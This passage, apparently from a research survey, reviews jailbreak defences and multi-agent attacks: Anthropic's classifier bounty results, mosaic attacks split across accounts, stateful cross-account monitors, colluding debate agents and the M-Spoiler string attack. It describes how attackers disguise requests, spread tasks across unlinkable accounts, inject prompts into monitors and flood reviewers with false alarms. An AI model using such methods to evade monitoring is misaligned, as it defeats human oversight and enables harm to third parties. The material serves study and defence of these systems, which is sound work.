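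Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six answers with about the same detail. However, this version refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version, which was not the one these people attacked, increased the share of live traffic that Anthropic's service refused by only 0.38 percentage points, and it increased computing costs by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

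A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that attackers could get around this design by scattering a harmful request through harmless material, or by having the model answer in terms that seemed innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the question. As with STACK, these attacks often made the model's answers worse. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 49% and 32.3% under two such disguises. The difference between the two lower scores suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce the quality of the answers less.

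Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the question and the answer together. To save compute, they then used a lightweight classifier to screen all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the final system, the lightweight classifier is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the guarded model produces internally as it writes. The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. A universal jailbreak is an attack that did so for all eight.

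| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Live traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap screen, then a better classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

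The fall in cost is large and clear. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because it rests on so few vulnerabilities. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would be expected to turn up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, but by chance they would turn up one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards during the programme. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

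People attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The zero for the third system in the table covers only the bounty programme. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a bounty programme can miss attacks that a more determined or better-equipped attacker would find. UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI also attacked various versions, but Cunningham and colleagues don't publish success rates for those tests.

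### When two safeguards are not two layers

In Anthropic's final system, the second classifier sees an exchange only if the probe flags it, so the two don't form a layered defence in the usual sense. An attack that keeps the probe's score low enough gets past both. Anthropic makes this harder by setting the probe to flag generously. It flagged about 5.5% of live traffic, and the system went on to refuse fewer than one in a hundred of those exchanges.

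The arrangement also gives the attacker less to learn from. The probe doesn't refuse messages itself, so the attacker sees the same result whether the probe passes a message or the second classifier clears it, unless the timing differs. Cunningham and colleagues don't report testing whether this slows a staged attack.

For flagged exchanges, the system combines the probe's and the classifier's scores with roughly equal weight. This works better than combining two ordinary classifiers because the probe's errors are more independent of the classifier's, as the fixed rules' errors were in Yang's tests.

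Unlike Anthropic's newer design, McKenzie and colleagues' design hides the user's message from the output classifier, because text that fools the input classifier might otherwise fool the output classifier too. But Cunningham and colleagues found that a classifier that can't see the question misses answers in disguised terms. Each design is therefore open to an attack that the other protects against. Cunningham and colleagues note that a service could run both kinds of output check, though this would cost more.

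Anthropic's results and those of Nasr and colleagues conflict less than the headline numbers suggest. Most of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues beat were much smaller models than Anthropic's classifiers, and the attacker needed only one successful injection. Anthropic concentrated on a few kinds of weapon and counted only attacks that worked across many questions. The attackers in its bounty programme also saw no confidence scores. An attacker with more computing power, better information or a lower standard of success could do better than the table suggests.

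### Defence by cooperating agents

Defenders can divide work among agents too. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks*, built a defence with four roles. One agent judges whether a message looks malicious and delays the reply or makes it vaguer. Another writes decoy answers that seem helpful but are useless to an attacker. A third analyses the conversation record for signs of an attack. A coordinator uses their results to decide whether to answer, delay, mislead or refuse.

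The decoys go further than hiding refusals. An attacker that mistakes a decoy for progress may keep pursuing an approach that doesn't work. This could be a particular problem for an automated team, because one agent's misjudgement of the reply would misdirect the others. In Li and colleagues' tests, the defence misled the attacker in about 34% of attack conversations, averaged over three models.

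The defence allowed harmful answers in 1.1% of attack conversations on GPT-5, 2.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.0% on DeepSeek-V3. The researchers emphasise an average reduction of 69% compared with five other defences. The best of those five on each model allowed 3.0%, 2.8% and 6.8% respectively, and the improvement over them was clear only on GPT-5. On DeepSeek-V3, a simple reminder to behave safely worked better against rephrased requests, letting through 7.9% compared with the defence's 13.8%.

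All four defending agents ran on GPT-5, whichever model they were protecting. Some of the benefit may therefore come from using a strong model several times per message. A fair test would give one GPT-5 defender as many tokens as the four agents used in total.

The defence also flagged 9% of harmless messages in a mixed test. If one message in a thousand were an attack, the defence would flag about 90 harmless messages for every real attack, and some of the users who sent them might receive deliberately misleading answers. No popular service could accept that rate, though it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, which comes from live traffic. Each turn also took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, and the system handled about a fifth fewer requests. Li and colleagues regard the delay as part of the defence because it slows a persistent attacker more than an occasional user.

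Their main test used 5,200 prepared prompts that didn't change in response to the defence. Each conversation moved from a plain request to more evasive ones. The researchers separately tested four existing attacks. One of them, PAIR, rewrites its prompt after each reply, and it succeeded 5% to 16% of the time on three older models. Nobody had designed an attack around the decoys. Nasr and colleagues broke defences with similarly low reported attack success rates by designing attacks specifically for them.

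### Which defences have faced a team

Of the defences discussed here, only the safety prompt has faced teams of agents in a published test.

| Defence | Attackers in the test | A team of agents? |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues' pipelines | Three ordinary attacks and one staged procedure | No |
| The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested | Automated searches and over 500 people | No |
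| A safety prompt | ATTCK-R, X-Teaming and two other attacks | Yes |
| Anthropic's classifiers | People in a bounty programme, and outside experts with automated tools | No |
| Li and colleagues' cooperating agents | Prepared prompts and four existing attacks | No |

Researchers have therefore tested the defences with the most layers only against people and single procedures, and have tested teams of agents against one of the weakest defences. A combined test would need an attack such as ATTCK-R, a pipeline with separate classifiers, and, for comparison, a single agent with the same token budget and access to the same refusals. The pipeline's refusal rate for honest messages would also need to be realistic, well below the 15% in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment. The test would cover only single conversations, so it would miss attackers who spread their requests over several accounts.

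## Splitting a harmful task over many agents and accounts

In a decomposition attack, an attacker splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, and can send each part from a different account. A burglar who wants to get into an office building could use one account to ask which company services the alarms, another to ask when the cleaners finish, and a third to ask how long a maintenance visit usually takes. A tenant might ask any of these questions, and the answers form a plan only when combined.

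A monitor that sees one conversation at a time cannot detect a harmful task split across many, however good it is, because the evidence lies in the other conversations. Teams of agents suit this kind of attack because only the orchestrator has the full goal. Each of the other agents receives only its own part, which contains nothing to trigger the underlying model's safety training.

### The same request in two conversations

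La Malfa and colleagues call such an attack a mosaic. They test for harm in each request with its answer, and also in the conversation as a whole. A mosaic is judged harmless at every turn but harmful as a whole conversation.

Their main argument depends on what they call an ambiguous fragment, a request that is harmless on its own and can occur in either an honest or a malicious conversation. In the honest one, an answer helps the user and a refusal is worthless. In the malicious one, any real answer completes the harm and a refusal prevents it.

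A defender without memory sees the same request in both conversations, so it must answer with the same probability *p* in each. Because the attacker chooses its own messages, it can always create the malicious conversation and succeed with probability at least *p*. The defender can rule out harm only by setting *p* to zero, which means always refusing the honest user. If *p* = 0.3, the attacker succeeds at least 30% of the time, and the defender still refuses the honest user 70% of the time.

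Remembering the last few messages doesn't solve the problem. If the defender can see the last ten messages, the attacker can send the revealing one first and then push it out of view with ten that an honest user might also send. The proof assumes that the defender sees only the user's messages. If it could also reread its own replies, it could remember the whole conversation by leaving itself notes in them.

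An attack spread over several accounts is harder to defend against than the same attack sent from one, because each account starts with an empty history. If a service monitors each account separately, each account's history shows only part of the attack, so the equivalence between a coordinated team and a single attacker doesn't cover this case.

### A running summary instead of a full record

La Malfa and colleagues describe a "watchman" that keeps a summary of the conversation, so the defender doesn't have to keep every message. The watchman updates the summary using the defender's last reply and the user's new message. A point in a conversation is unsafe to answer if an answer there could lead to harm even when the defender refuses everything afterwards. The watchman is exact if it never gives the same summary to a safe point and an unsafe one.

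With an exact watchman, the defender can prevent all harm by answering at safe points and refusing at unsafe ones. In any conversation, the defender gives the last real answer at a safe point and refuses everything afterwards, so no harm can follow. If the defender never gives a real answer, there is no harm either, assuming refusals alone can't cause any.

The defender also stays useful, but only under the stronger assumption that honest users never need an answer at an unsafe point. This may often be false, because a security tester and an intruder might send the same messages in the same order. Even a perfect record of the conversation wouldn't distinguish them in that case.

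An exact watchman has to track which fragments have already appeared. A mosaic of *m* fragments has 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible combinations, and the watchman can need a different summary for each. If two combinations shared a summary, the attacker could send the fragments missing from one of them. That would complete the mosaic in one case but not the other, and the watchman couldn't tell the two cases apart. Memory isn't the main difficulty, though, because 20 yes-or-no entries are enough to record which of the 1,048,576 combinations of 20 fragments has appeared.

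Recognising which combinations are harmful can be much harder. Suppose the watchman remembers 20 items and can only ask a judge whether a particular set of them, together with the new request, is harmful. If the judge's answers follow no pattern, the watchman may have to ask about all 1,048,576 sets to be sure that none is harmful. If adding items never makes a harmful set harmless, one question about all 20 together is enough. Extra information usually doesn't make a harmful set harmless, but it may lead a real judge to call the set harmless. Attackers got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers partly by surrounding a harmful request with harmless material.

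La Malfa and colleagues also analyse watchmen that make mistakes. If a watchman misses an unsafe point with probability at most δ, the chance of harm over *N* turns is at most *N*δ. A 1% miss rate could mean up to a 20% chance of harm over 20 turns, so long tasks need a very low miss rate. False alarms don't build up in the same way. If helpfulness adds up over the turns, wrongly refusing 5% of useful requests reduces the total by at most 5%.

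These guarantees use the miss rate on the worst possible conversation, which can be far higher than the average on a benchmark. A monitor might classify 99.9% of ordinary conversations correctly and still fail every time against an attacker who has found a conversation it misclassifies.

### Training attackers and defenders against each other

The researchers also trained models to carry out mosaic attacks and to resist them. They gave each of three open models two small sets of additional weights, one for attacking and one for defending, and left the original model unchanged. The attacker and defender then played against each other in multi-turn conversations, and a judging model scored the results.

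A defender scored only on safety could do best by refusing every request. The researchers therefore included harmless requests in training and measured how often the defender refused them. The table shows results for 100 harmful requests held back from training and for requests from WildJailbreak, a separate collection. The middle three columns give attack success rates (ASRs) in per cent. When only one side was trained, it played against the untrained version of the other.

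| Model | Test | Neither trained | Attacker trained | Defender trained | Harmless requests refused, before and after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | Held-back requests | 17.0 | 29.0 | 7.7 | 0.0, 0.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | WildJailbreak | 15.4 | 17.8 | 7.3 | 1.4, 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Held-back requests | 63.0 | 74.3 | 48.5 | 0.0, 5.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | WildJailbreak | 42.1 | 50.8 | 36.2 | 0.1, 10.6 |
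| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Held-back requests | 7.5 | 17.3 | 4.6 | 0.0, 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | WildJailbreak | 6.0 | 8.4 | 3.8 | not reported |

WildJailbreak is the better test of whether the training works on new goals. The attacker's improvement on it was clear only for Gemma, and the defender's was clearest for Qwen. La Malfa and colleagues also describe a third collection, AdvBench, as unseen, but they report in their appendix that 475 of its 520 requests were in the training set.

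Training helped the defender more than the attacker in a further test of Qwen on 1,040 requests from AdvBench and WildJailbreak. The attack success rate fell from 18.6% with neither side trained to 10.9% with both trained. But the trained defender also refused 7.4% of harmless requests, up from 2.1%, so some of its gain probably came from refusing more requests in general.

The timing of the refusals also suggests this. In attacks based on WildJailbreak requests, the untrained Qwen defender refused 27% of first messages and 54% of third ones. After training, it refused 42% and 74%. A first message has no history, so the increase there can't come from better use of memory. Gemma's defender came closer to the theory's recommendation. With training, its refusal rate stayed at 2–3% on first messages and rose from 7% to 22% on third ones.

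The experiments used one attacker in one short conversation that the defender could read in full, so they don't test a watchman or an attack across several accounts. Crescendo is an attack that escalates gradually instead of splitting a request into harmless parts. The training cut Crescendo's success rate from 73% to 61% on Gemma but made almost no difference on the other two models.

Some harmful tasks may also be hard to split. La Malfa and colleagues had a model divide 40,000 harmful requests into parts, and in 38.8% of cases a second model judged that the parts together kept the original meaning. The second model didn't check whether each part looked harmless, so fewer than 38.8% might work as attacks. But a better model might find divisions that the first model missed.

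### An attack that one monitor cannot see whole

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built and tested an attack that spreads its work over separate accounts. An orchestrator receives the whole goal and gives each of several agents a narrow subtask. Each agent starts with a fresh conversation and is never given the whole goal. A database collects the agents' results for the orchestrator to combine, and a checking tool periodically tests whether the task is complete.

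The researchers used difficult exercises from Cybench, a collection of computer security problems. They treated these exercises as forbidden for the experiment, but don't suggest that real services should refuse them. The orchestrator was gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and the other agents used the stronger GPT-5.2. The monitor, a smaller OpenAI model, saw only the GPT-5.2 conversations, as a company would if the attacker ran the orchestrator elsewhere.

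Brown and colleagues compared this attack with three others, using the same monitor and instructions throughout. One gave GPT-5.2 the whole task, another used an ordinary team of agents, and the last split the task into steps within one conversation. At modest false-alarm rates, the monitor caught nearly every attack split within one conversation but only about 20% of those spread over accounts. The distributed attack could also take more than twice as many actions before detection. On average, the monitor caught the single-conversation attack while it was still gaining access, but the distributed attack could carry out nearly the whole intrusion before being caught.

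The comparison is good evidence that separate accounts hide an attack from this kind of monitor. Attackers have also used the approach outside the laboratory. Brown and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic identified by combining evidence from separate sessions.

### Whether the team was also more capable

Brown and colleagues also report that gpt-oss-120b solved none of the exercises alone but 36.7–40.0% when it directed GPT-5.2 agents. A weak model can therefore coordinate stronger ones, but this doesn't show that the team was better than a single attacker, because that attacker could have given the exercises directly to GPT-5.2.

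An appendix reports that GPT-5.2 alone succeeded in 16 of 36 attempts (44.4%), but these were three attempts at each of 12 exercises, while the team attempted only ten. The ten appear to be the same set with two left out. If so, GPT-5.2 succeeded in between 10 and 16 of its 30 attempts at those ten, or 33–53%, depending on how it did on the other two. The team's score falls within that range, so it is not evidence that the team was more capable than its strongest member.

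Adding more agents didn't reliably help either. The team solved 23.3% of exercises with 3 agents, 36.7% with 10 and 20.0% with 20. These differences are uncertain because there were so few exercises, but a weak orchestrator may have trouble combining the results of 20 agents.

Other agents added little when the orchestrator was stronger. GLM-5, another open model, solved 90% of the ten exercises alone. When it directed GPT-5.2 agents, it solved 90% if it hid the purpose of their work from them and 100% if it didn't.

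The attack within a single conversation provides the strongest evidence that splitting a task improves performance. The table shows the results on the 12 exercises.

| Arrangement | Exercises solved |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b alone | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 44.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b passes the whole task to GPT-5.2 | 41.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b splits the task in advance | 27.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b chooses each step after reading the last result | 63.9% |

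Agents that chose each step based on the last result did better than GPT-5.2 alone, while agents that followed a fixed plan did worse. As with the attacks on chatbots, reacting to replies seems to have mattered more than dividing the work. But the lead over GPT-5.2 is seven successes in 36 attempts, and the comparison doesn't hold the number of tokens equal, so using more tokens could explain some of it.

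The most successful arrangement kept everything in one conversation, where the standard monitor caught almost every attack. The distributed team evaded the monitor much more often but solved fewer exercises. Its advantage over a single attacker was therefore concealment, which came from separating the conversations and running the orchestrator outside the monitor's coverage.

### Grouping related requests across accounts

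To catch distributed attacks, Brown and colleagues built a stateful monitor that looks for related requests from different accounts. A standard monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then computes the request's embedding and compares it with the centres of existing groups of similar requests. The request joins the nearest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough.

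Each group keeps its most suspicious examples. A new request triggers a review if it is suspicious enough by itself, or if the group has gathered enough moderately suspicious examples, even if none would have triggered a review alone. In the review, a language model assesses the evidence together and determines whether to allow the request.

The groups make this fast enough to run on live traffic. Comparing a new request with the group centres is quick because there are far fewer of them than earlier conversations. Comparing it with every conversation would take longer as the record grew. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of requests. The rest had to wait for the language model to read the evidence.

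The groups provide approximate monitoring across many accounts. They keep selected evidence instead of the whole record, and they depend on parts of the same attack having similar embeddings. The monitor would find less evidence of an attack whose parts have little in common or appear only once each.

The researchers mixed the attacks with harmless conversations from coding, web and customer-service agents. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 81.1–87.2% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.35–3.09% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75.0%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.72%. At 100 to one, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% and the standard one 55%, both with a false-alarm rate of 1.47%.

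At the higher volume, a more sensitive setting caught 85.0% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 4.30%. To catch as many, the standard monitor needed a false-alarm rate of 9.01%.

The claim that the stateful monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier comes from the same setting. Attackers completed 25.4 harmful steps before detection under the stateful monitor, compared with 37.2 under a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of attacks. Brown and colleagues count a missed attack at its full length, so part of the gain comes from catching attacks that the standard monitor missed.

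Some services may see more false alarms than these rates suggest. Honest security work often resembles an attack, and the harmless conversations probably contained little of it. A company with many security professionals as customers might have to wrongly refuse more of them to catch the same share of attacks.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks from 1,159 user accounts. They could also see each request's suspicion score and group, which few real attackers would be able to see.

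The researchers found two main weaknesses in the monitor. An attacker could delay a review by scattering related requests over neighbouring groups, and ambiguous examples could stay in a group's memory and cause false alarms. They changed the monitor to search several related groups at once, remove duplicates and show the language model only the most suspicious examples.

The monitor stopped all 29 sessions in which attackers split a task within one conversation. It also stopped 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which they aimed prompt injections at the monitor. It did not stop the other 18%, which shows that attackers can also target a language model that reads evidence from them.

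The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, though it wasn't designed to. People developing a jailbreak tend to try variants from several accounts, and the monitor groups those variants together. It was more likely to flag a request when more related activity had built up across sessions, so an attacker who makes repeated attempts leaves more evidence than one who sends a few well-prepared messages. Brown and colleagues still conclude that a determined attacker can hide evidence and complete parts of a task.

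### False alarms as traffic grows

A monitor can also fail because it produces more alarms than anyone can handle. If there are *B* harmless conversations for every attack, the number of false alarms for each attack caught is

*B* × false-alarm rate ÷ share of attacks caught.

If each attack consists of 20 conversations, Brown and colleagues' two traffic levels correspond to 200 and 2,000 harmless conversations per attack. The last row of the table assumes that the monitor works just as well with a million, which is probably optimistic.

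| Harmless conversations per attack | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.35% | 81.1% | about 6 |
| 2,000 | 1.47% | 65.8% | about 45 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.47% | 65.8% | about 22,000 |

With ten times as much harmless traffic, false alarms per attack caught rise almost eightfold, even though the false-alarm rate is lower. With a million harmless conversations per attack, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0007% to give ten false alarms per attack caught. A rate of 0.05%, the share of live traffic that Anthropic's latest classifiers refused, would give about 760.

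The effect of false alarms depends on how alarms are handled. Brown and colleagues' monitor automatically refuses the requests it flags, so false alarms block honest users. If people review the alarms first, a backlog builds up. Suppose the million conversations and the single attack all happen in one day, and reviewers can check 500 of the roughly 14,700 alarms. If they choose at random and the monitor has detected the attack, they have a 3.4% chance of checking that alarm. Since the monitor detects only 65.8% of attacks, their overall chance of finding the attack is about 2%.

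An attacker who doubled the number of alarms would halve that chance without getting any messages past the monitor. Many agents could easily cause this kind of overload by volume. But a stateful monitor is best at detecting large numbers of related requests from many accounts. Brown and colleagues varied only the amount of harmless traffic and didn't test attackers who deliberately cause alarms, so their results don't show which effect would be stronger.

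They do report that the stateful monitor's advantage over the standard one narrows as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. The detection rates above don't show this directly, because the false-alarm rates differ between the two traffic levels. The advantage probably narrows because more harmless requests happen to resemble parts of an attack, which makes each group less informative.

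### Remedies outside the monitor

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find that a monitor relying on requests alone cannot reliably stop attackers who can retry after a refusal and use accounts the service cannot link, at least not without refusing many honest users. They suggest giving the service more information about who is behind an account, making new accounts costly, or limiting what users can do with the answers.

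Identity checks can make a stateful monitor more useful. Suppose an attacker splits a task into 20 parts and wants a separate account for each. If an account requires only an email address, the attacker can easily open 20. If each requires a verified identity, the attacker must obtain 20 identities or send several parts from one account, where the monitor can connect them. Payment and reputation requirements also make new accounts harder to open. Rate limits restrict what each account can do, but they achieve little if the attacker can easily open another.

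Limits on access can work even when a company cannot link accounts. The company could reserve its strongest security tools for approved organisations, or let an agent act only on systems the customer has permission to test. It could also run the agent's work in a closed environment and check the results before releasing them. An attacker might still collect harmless-looking answers, but would have fewer ways to turn them into an intrusion.

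Sun and colleagues note that such measures restrict access and that attackers may find ways around them, for example by buying or stealing verified accounts. Identity checks also exclude some honest users and require companies to hold more personal data. Credentials that prove a person is eligible without revealing who they are could reduce the loss of privacy. Sun and colleagues tested monitors rather than these remedies, so their results don't show how much protection the remedies would add.

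## Malicious agents working together inside a multi-agent system

A group of agents can reach an answer by debate, by vote or under a supervisor. In a debate, each agent writes an answer, reads some of the others' answers and writes a new one in the next round. In a vote, a program counts the final answers and takes the most common one. A supervisor is an orchestrator that builds the answer from its workers' results. Many systems combine these methods, for example by ending a debate with a vote.

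A malicious agent can vote for a wrong answer, persuade honest agents of it during a debate, or give a supervisor a false result. If the attacker controls the supervisor, the system may produce a wrong answer even when every worker is honest.

Extra malicious agents help an attacker even without coordination. Suppose five agents debate and vote, and each honest agent independently has a 25% chance of believing the attacker's wrong answer. With one malicious agent, the attacker wins the vote if at least two of the four honest agents believe the answer, which happens 26% of the time. With two malicious agents, the attacker needs only one of the three honest agents to believe it, which happens 58% of the time. A fair test of coordination therefore has to compare coordinated and uncoordinated attacks that use the same number of malicious agents.

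### Two attackers, with and without cooperation

*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* describes an experiment in which five agents, two of them malicious, discussed multiple-choice questions for three rounds and then voted. Both malicious agents argued for the same wrong answer, which the researchers had chosen in advance. The questions came from tests of general knowledge, common sense and logic, with 400 from each.

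The researchers compared three kinds of attack. Independent attackers argued for the wrong answer without coordinating. Collusive attackers followed coordination patterns from earlier work. Cooperative attackers read each other's last message before either endorsing its argument or adding a new one. The table gives the ASR averaged over the three tests. The ASR here is the share of questions on which the group chose the attackers' answer.

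| Model behind all five agents | Independent | Collusive | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 36.0% | 37.6% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 67.9% | 74.8% | 80.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 80.3% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| Average | 61.42% | 64.17% | 67.19% |

With no defence in place, the average attack success rate was 5.8 percentage points higher when the attackers cooperated than when they acted independently, and the share of correct answers fell from 35.67% to 30.33%. The abstract calls this fall a "relative drop of 5.34%", but 5.34 is the difference in percentage points, and the relative drop is 15%. The paper's tables don't give the group's accuracy without malicious members, so they don't show how much damage the attackers did in total.

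About 70% of the total increase in attack success rate came from GPT-5-Nano. The gains on individual tests were at most 6.25 points with Qwen-Plus and 3 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which could be due to chance with 400 questions. Independent attackers already succeeded so often against GPT-3.5-Turbo that cooperation could add little.

The cooperative attackers also had more information, because they could always see each other's messages. Two independent attackers might never see each other's, since the five agents were connected in a tree, which links only four of the ten possible pairs. The gain may therefore come from the private channel, from the strategy of endorsing or adding arguments, or from both. Separating these effects would require a test with attackers who see each other's messages but have no instructions on how to use them.

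### Correcting false statements before they spread

The same researchers propose a defence called STAR, short for Sentence-Level Trustworthiness Analysis and Rectification. After each round, a language model checks every sentence of every agent's message. It labels each sentence true or false, rates its confidence from 0 to 1, and writes a correction for each one it labels false.

STAR then adds up the confidence scores of the sentences it has labelled false. If an agent's total exceeds 0.3, STAR treats the agent as suspicious and puts the corrections into that agent's message before the others read it. STAR leaves the rest of the message unchanged, so the group keeps any true information in it. STAR also excludes suspicious agents from the final vote.

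With STAR, the groups answered 69.6% of questions correctly under cooperative attack and 70.0% under independent attack. The attack success rate was about 19% in both cases, so cooperation no longer gave the attackers an advantage. That makes sense if the checking model relies on its own knowledge, because a second agent's endorsement then doesn't make it more likely to accept a false statement.

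Correcting messages helped more than excluding suspicious agents' votes. Under cooperative attack, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 62.7% when the researchers let suspicious agents vote, and to 42.5% when they removed the corrections instead. Uncorrected messages have probably persuaded some honest agents by the time of the vote, and those agents' votes still count.

STAR also did better than the other defences in most settings. G-Safeguard, which analyses the network of agents to find and isolate malicious ones, averaged 59.3% correct under cooperative attack. STAR doubled the tokens used per question, from about 17,700 to 36,000. ARGUS, another defence that corrects false information, used about 135,600.

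The checking model may also have helped because it knew the answers. It sees each question and could probably have answered many of them itself, so its corrections may fix honest agents' mistakes as well as malicious agents' lies. The researchers could have separated these effects by measuring the checker's accuracy alone and STAR's effect on a group with no attackers. STAR would be less useful on questions that the checker can't answer better than the agents can.

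The researchers report that STAR identified more than 70% of malicious agents in every setting, but they don't report how often it wrongly accused honest ones. STAR can treat up to three of the five agents as suspicious in a round. The attackers didn't adapt to STAR. Attackers that did might use true but misleading statements, or try to redirect the checker with a prompt injection, since it reads everything they write.

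### Why a mostly true message gets past an embedding detector

Detectors like those in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, which classify messages by their embeddings, work when malicious messages look unusual, but they can miss a convincing lie that is almost identical to an honest answer.

A malicious message may need to differ only slightly from an honest one. In an example from the STAR study, the question is why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium, and the correct option is "concert". The malicious agent argues for "building". It correctly says that the performance needs power for lighting and sound, and that a modern concert depends on the building's infrastructure, but then concludes that the building's need for electricity matters most. The message shares its subject and much of its vocabulary with an honest answer, so their embeddings are probably close.

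Lowering the detector's threshold would catch more such messages but also cause more false alarms. Suppose that honest messages are on average 0.30 from the centre of the harmless ones, that these distances follow a bell curve, and that 95% of them are below 0.45. A threshold of 0.45 would wrongly flag 5% of honest messages. A threshold low enough to catch a lie at a distance of 0.35 would wrongly flag about 29%. An attacker who can measure embeddings could keep rewording the lie until it was even closer to the centre.

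Attackers who cooperate could be harder to detect if the detector compares each message with the others in the same discussion. Two attackers who repeat each other's argument would shift the centre of the group's messages towards the lie, and an honest agent who disagreed might then look like the outlier.

Checking individual sentences avoids this problem because the checker looks at what a sentence claims, not how unusual it is. The checker can still miss a plausible lie. In the stadium example, STAR's checker correctly labelled the conclusion false, but with a confidence of only 0.40, just above the 0.3 threshold. The researchers say that language models tend to be less confident when identifying false statements than when confirming true ones.

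### How collusion compares with other attacks

The results from *TAMAS* suggest that collusion is one of the less effective ways to attack a group of agents. The benchmark has systems of four specialised agents in news, education, finance, healthcare and law, with 50 test cases for each type of attack. The table shows the average ASR over ten models for three arrangements of the agents. In the first, a supervisor assigns the work. In the second, the agents take turns in a fixed order, and in the third, each agent chooses who goes next.

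| Attack | Supervisor | Fixed order | Agents choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of authority in the user's request | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Malicious instruction in the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| One agent that gives wrong or nonsensical output | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Prompt injection in material that agents read | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| Agents that contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |
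| Colluding agents | 4% | 13% | 3% |

The paper's text gives collusion a success rate of 2–16%, but its detailed results range from 0% to 34%. Even the highest figure, for a small Llama model whose agents took turns in a fixed order, was below the average for a single disruptive agent.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the attacks had different goals. Colluding agents had to cause a particular malicious action, whereas a disruptive agent could do damage just by producing nonsense. In several cases, one colluder completed its malicious task and the other failed, which lowered the score. The systems almost never refused to cooperate with colluding agents. In most failed cases, they tried to carry out the malicious task but didn't complete it, so the low ASR may be due more to poor execution than to good defences.

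The benchmark also has no test in which the same agents pursue the same goal without coordinating, so it can't show whether coordination helped the colluding agents. Its results do suggest that an attacker who can write the user's request has little reason to compromise several agents.

### Misleading a group by knowing one member

An attacker may not need to control any agent in the group. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents M-Spoiler, an attack designed for someone who knows only one of the agents. The attacker adds a machine-optimised string of text to the question the group is discussing, to make that agent give a wrong answer and keep defending it.

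M-Spoiler prepares this text by simulating a debate. The known agent argues with a copy of itself that is told to disagree whenever the agent gives the answer the attacker wants. Another copy selects the most stubborn of several objections. The program then adjusts the text so that the known agent sticks to the wrong answer throughout the debate. An ordinary optimised string only has to work on the agent's first reply, so another agent can more easily talk the known agent out of the wrong answer.

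The researchers asked pairs of agents to classify harmful requests as harmful or safe. The attack succeeded only if both agents agreed that a request was safe. The known agent used the open model Qwen2. The table shows the results with different partners.

| Partner model | Ordinary optimised string | M-Spoiler |
|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen2 | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3 | 72.9% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 | 25.7% | 57.6% |
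| Mistral | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| Guanaco | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| Vicuna | 6.6% | 7.6% |

One attacker can therefore mislead some pairs almost every time, though the result depends heavily on the partner. Liu and colleagues also found the attack generally became less effective as groups grew. M-Spoiler succeeded 64.6% of the time when Qwen2 worked with both Llama models, but adding Vicuna reduced the rate to 14.6%. The rate also fell in tests with up to 101 agents, where 100 copies of Llama 3 could outvote the known agent.

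A larger group helps less if its members share a weakness, just as extra layers of defence help less if they have the same blind spot. Vicuna's effect suggests that a different model may protect a group better than another copy of one it already has, but the tests changed both the number of agents and the mix of models.

Filtering out text to which a language model assigns low probability worked well against the machine-optimised strings, but was largely ineffective against a method that produces more natural text. Asking each agent to check its own answer before the debate helped somewhat.

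### Routing an attack through a network of agents

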